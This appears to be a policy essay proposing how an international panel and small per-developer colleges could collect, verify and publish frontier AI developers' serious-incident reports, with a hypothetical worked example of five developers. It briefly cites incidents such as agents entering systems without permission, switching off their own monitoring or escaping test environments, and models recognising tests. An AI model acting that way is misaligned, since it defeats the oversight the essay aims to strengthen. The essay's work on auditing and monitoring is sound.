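In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing developers is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. The five developers presumably define a serious incident differently, so the sum of their existing figures would mean little.

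An example from finance shows what a template might look like. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes that financial regulators report incidents involving AI trading systems to a partly public database. Gupta and colleagues searched regulators' websites and found 20 such incidents since 2010, none of which appeared in any of four well-known databases of AI incidents. Their template has 15 fields, including the type of system, whether a human was supervising it and whether a safety mechanism was triggered. An incident counts as significant if it moves a price by more than 5 percent or trading volume by more than 20 percent from its recent average. To hide which firms were involved, the template uses percentages instead of amounts and leaves out all dates.

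Leaving out dates makes it harder to identify a firm, but it also hides whether several firms had the same problem in the same week. This makes the database less useful for real-time monitoring by central banks, which the authors hoped it could support. They tested the design on 2,999 synthetic records modelled on the 20 real cases, so the patterns they found are weak evidence about actual markets.

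An AI panel could avoid this trade-off by keeping two versions of each record, a confidential one with the date, the method the agent used and the system it got into, and a public one without those details. The template should also define "serious" by what happened, such as an agent entering a system without permission or switching off its own monitoring. It should record how many hours the developer's agents ran, because a developer with ten times as many agents will normally have more incidents even if its agents are equally safe.

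If developers put most of their incidents under "other", the template needs rewriting.

### 4. Form a small college for each developer

The developer's home authority would chair the college and invite two or three foreign testing institutes and two scientists from the panel. A larger college would give more countries a say but, as in banking, would make leaks more likely.

For the scientists, the panel could borrow rules from *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine learning conference. Under the proposal, a confidential committee of five to seven people would check evidence that safety papers rely on but their authors can't publish. Members would serve fixed three-year terms. Academics could join only if they had received no money from a frontier developer for two years, and staff of evaluation organisations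 only if no single developer provided most of their organisation's funding. The system would log every time a member opened a file.

Reviewers would also not learn the authors' names. Anonymity works less well with five developers, because a scientist who reads about an incident in a well-known coding tool will know which developer it involves. The funding rules and access logs are more useful than anonymity.

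Developers want stricter controls. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the measures under discussion include having a company's employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar would protect trade secrets, but if it applied to everyone in the colleges, nobody could compare the five developers. The two panel scientists should therefore sit in all five colleges, even though this makes them valuable targets for spies and recruiters.

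Hackers already target AI assessors. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach METR's internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses. College members should therefore read the records on the home authority's computers and take away only notes that the authority has checked.

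Nuclear inspection offers some evidence that precautions encourage sharing. The International Atomic Energy Agency wanted intelligence from governments that feared exposing their sources. According to Trager and colleagues, it had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few of them see the material and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the agency's head privately. Research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, which Trager and colleagues cite, suggests that governments shared more as a result. But the nuclear powers had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Governments with leading AI developers have fewer interests in common, and Trager and colleagues expect them to hold some information back whatever the precautions.

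A college is failing if its members learn about incidents from the news.

### 5. Fix the publication rule before the data arrive

Someone has to decide what the public may read. If the developer decides, it will share more with the college but can keep bad results from the public. If the panel decides, readers have more reason to trust the report, but the developer will share less.

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published in October under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or delete any passage, though Anthropic deleted nothing. Under new terms in November, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic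 then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The new terms were still better for readers. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained less worth deleting. In November METR had seen far more and was free to publish its main conclusions, including a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned about the dispute but could not judge who was right.

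A panel could allow deletions on two grounds, much as the IMF does. The first is that the passage could help someone misuse a model or attack a system, and the second is that it would reveal a trade secret. Anthropic gives both as reasons for not publishing everything. The second needs limits because what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with evidence about risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. The home authority should therefore settle disputes, and the panel should publish the number of deletions and say which conclusions they affect. If a developer asks for many more deletions when its results are bad, it is probably protecting its reputation.

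### 6. Check the returns

The five developers, A to E, report 2, 3, 4, 6 and 45 serious incidents. E appears to have by far the biggest problem.

The college could check the records or test the monitoring that produced them. Checking the records takes less work and can catch a developer that hid an incident, but it can't find incidents the developer never noticed.

The colleges could check whether the developers use the same definition by asking each to classify the same 20 invented case files, much as American regulators compared banks' estimates for the same loans. If E calls 15 of the files serious and D calls only 5, then E's 45 incidents might be only about 15 by D's standard.

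If the definitions match, inspectors then visit each developer and run ten harmless scripts that imitate an agent breaking the rules, counting how many the developer catches. Because the inspectors write the scripts, a model's ability to recognise a test doesn't affect the result. Dividing the number of reported incidents by the share of scripts caught gives a rough estimate of the true number.

| Developer | Incidents reported | Planted incidents caught, out of 10 | Estimated true number |
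|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 60 |
| E | 45 | 9 | 50 |

D may have had more incidents than E and missed nearly all of them, but ten tests are too few to be sure. D's monitoring might catch anything from 2 to 40 percent of incidents, so the true number could be between 15 and 300. The result is still a good reason to run more tests at D, because a college has to question some returns to check them properly.

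### What to publish about the 60 incidents

The panel can't safely publish the total, because E accounts for 75 percent of it. D could subtract its own 6 from 60 and conclude that E had at most 54, which is only 20 percent above the true figure. The total would also mislead other readers, because it implies an average of 12 per developer, although four of the five reported 6 or fewer.

| What the panel publishes | What a reader learns | What E loses |
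|---|---|---|
| No number, only that all five developers reported serious incidents | The problem is common, but not how common or whether it is growing | Almost nothing |
| One of the five reported more than 10 | One developer reported far more than the panel's threshold | Little, unless readers work out that it was E |
| Each developer's name and number | Who reported what, and how it changes each year | Customers, and some of its reason to look for incidents |
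| Nothing, but governments get a private warning | Nothing | Some freedom, if a government delays a release or restricts its models |

Publishing no number is the safest option for the developers but the least useful to everyone else. It might be acceptable in a pilot year, when nobody yet trusts the data.

The count above a threshold is more informative, but only if the panel chose the threshold before seeing the data. Two developers are above 5, one is above 10 and none are above 50, so the panel could otherwise pick a threshold to get the count it wanted. The count also may not protect E for long. A, B, C and D would each like to announce that they were below 10, and once all four had done so, everyone would know that E was above it.

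If the panel named the developers, customers could avoid an unsafe one, and journalists could ask what it was doing about the problem. But here the names would mislead them, since E would lose business for having good monitoring, while D would look fairly safe because it had missed most of its incidents. The following year, E could improve its figure by monitoring less. If the panel also published the share of planted incidents that each developer caught, the publicity would encourage developers to look harder for incidents.

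A private warning can include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how an agent got out of its test environment. But the home government may want to protect its developer, and foreign governments may pass the details on to their own companies. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a safety standard to other countries without explaining the technical reason for it, though they concede this may be less persuasive.

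The panel could combine these outputs. It could publish the count above 10 immediately and have the colleges privately warn the home governments of D and E. The warning about D would be the more urgent one, and this would have been hard to guess from the original returns. After a year, the panel could publish every developer's name, number and catch rate, whether or not the developer had fixed the problem.

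### Proposals that would start elsewhere

Trager and colleagues agree that national regulators should deal with the companies, but they would write the rules first. Governments would agree on minimum standards, the international body would certify the countries that enforced them, and certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones. Without data, the first standards would be partly guesswork. But access to foreign markets would give governments a strong reason to cooperate, which a panel asking for incident reports can't offer.

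In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a commission would build scientific consensus while a different organisation would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. This separation would keep the scientists further from the politics of enforcement, but they might then never see the confidential evidence. The paper also suggests that a commission with broad political representation may struggle to reach consensus and that less formal expert panels might respond faster, which is an argument for small colleges.

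GovAI wants developers to start hosting assessors now, without waiting for a law or a common template, and the assessors to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Early access would show what a template should contain, but the derivatives databases illustrate the risk of standardising too late.

Cotra makes the most fundamental objection, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". The public would have to rely on such judgment if a college reached its verdict from secret records. Publishing the template, the case files and the catch rates would partly meet her objection, because outside researchers could then criticise the method. They still couldn't check whether the college had classified E's 45 incidents correctly.
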